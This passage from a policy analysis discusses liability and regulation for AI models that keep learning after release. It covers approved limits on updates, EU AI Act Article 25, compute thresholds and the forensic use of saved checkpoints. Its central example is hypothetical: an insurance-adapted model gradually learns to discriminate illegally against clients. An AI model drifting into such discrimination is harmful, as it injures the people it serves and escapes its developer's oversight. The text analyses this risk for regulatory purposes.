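Regulators could instead approve the limits on learning, such as a fixed share of safety training or a maximum distance from the tested checkpoint. This would fit the FDA's suggestion to set boundaries for automatic updates. But the developer would have to show that these limits keep the system's behaviour within bounds, and so far researchers have proved this only for small systems.

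### Liability when users change the model

Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which nobody intends the harm. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the adapted version for a long time and, as a result, it learns to discriminate illegally against clients.

The agent's use of the model caused the change, but the agent probably could not have detected it. The developer knows most about how such models behave but no longer controls what this one learns. The software company knows the rules of the insurance industry and chose to sell a model that could change. Wilf-Townsend does not say which of them should be liable. He mainly argues that AI companies are natural targets for regulation because they now have both the expertise and the control, and that continual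 learning could separate the expertise from the control.

He thinks there is a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately change a model to do something illegal. But such users may be hard to find or unable to pay, so the threat of liability may not deter them. Regulators could monitor individual copies, which would intrude on users' privacy, or they could regulate how developers allow their models to change. The second approach would make developers responsible for something they still control.

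Learning after release also complicates decisions about which models to regulate. Some laws, including parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, treat the computing power used in training as a rough measure of a model's abilities. Wilf-Townsend notes that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities during use.

The EU AI Act partly settles who is responsible for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a company that makes a substantial modification to such a system takes on the duties of its provider. This clearly covers a company that deliberately retrains a system for a new purpose. It is less clear whether an insurance agent "makes" a modification by using a system that learns.

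To apportion liability, a court would need to know what caused the discrimination, and Oxford AIGI warns that the original training, later learning and the interaction between them may be hard to separate. Saved checkpoints and update logs would help. Investigators could give the same client's details to the developer's original model, the insurance version as sold and the agent's current version. If only the current version discriminated, they could retrain copies of the version as sold on different parts of the agent's history to find out which experiences contributed. They could not run these comparisons if the model had learned on hardware that nobody could copy.
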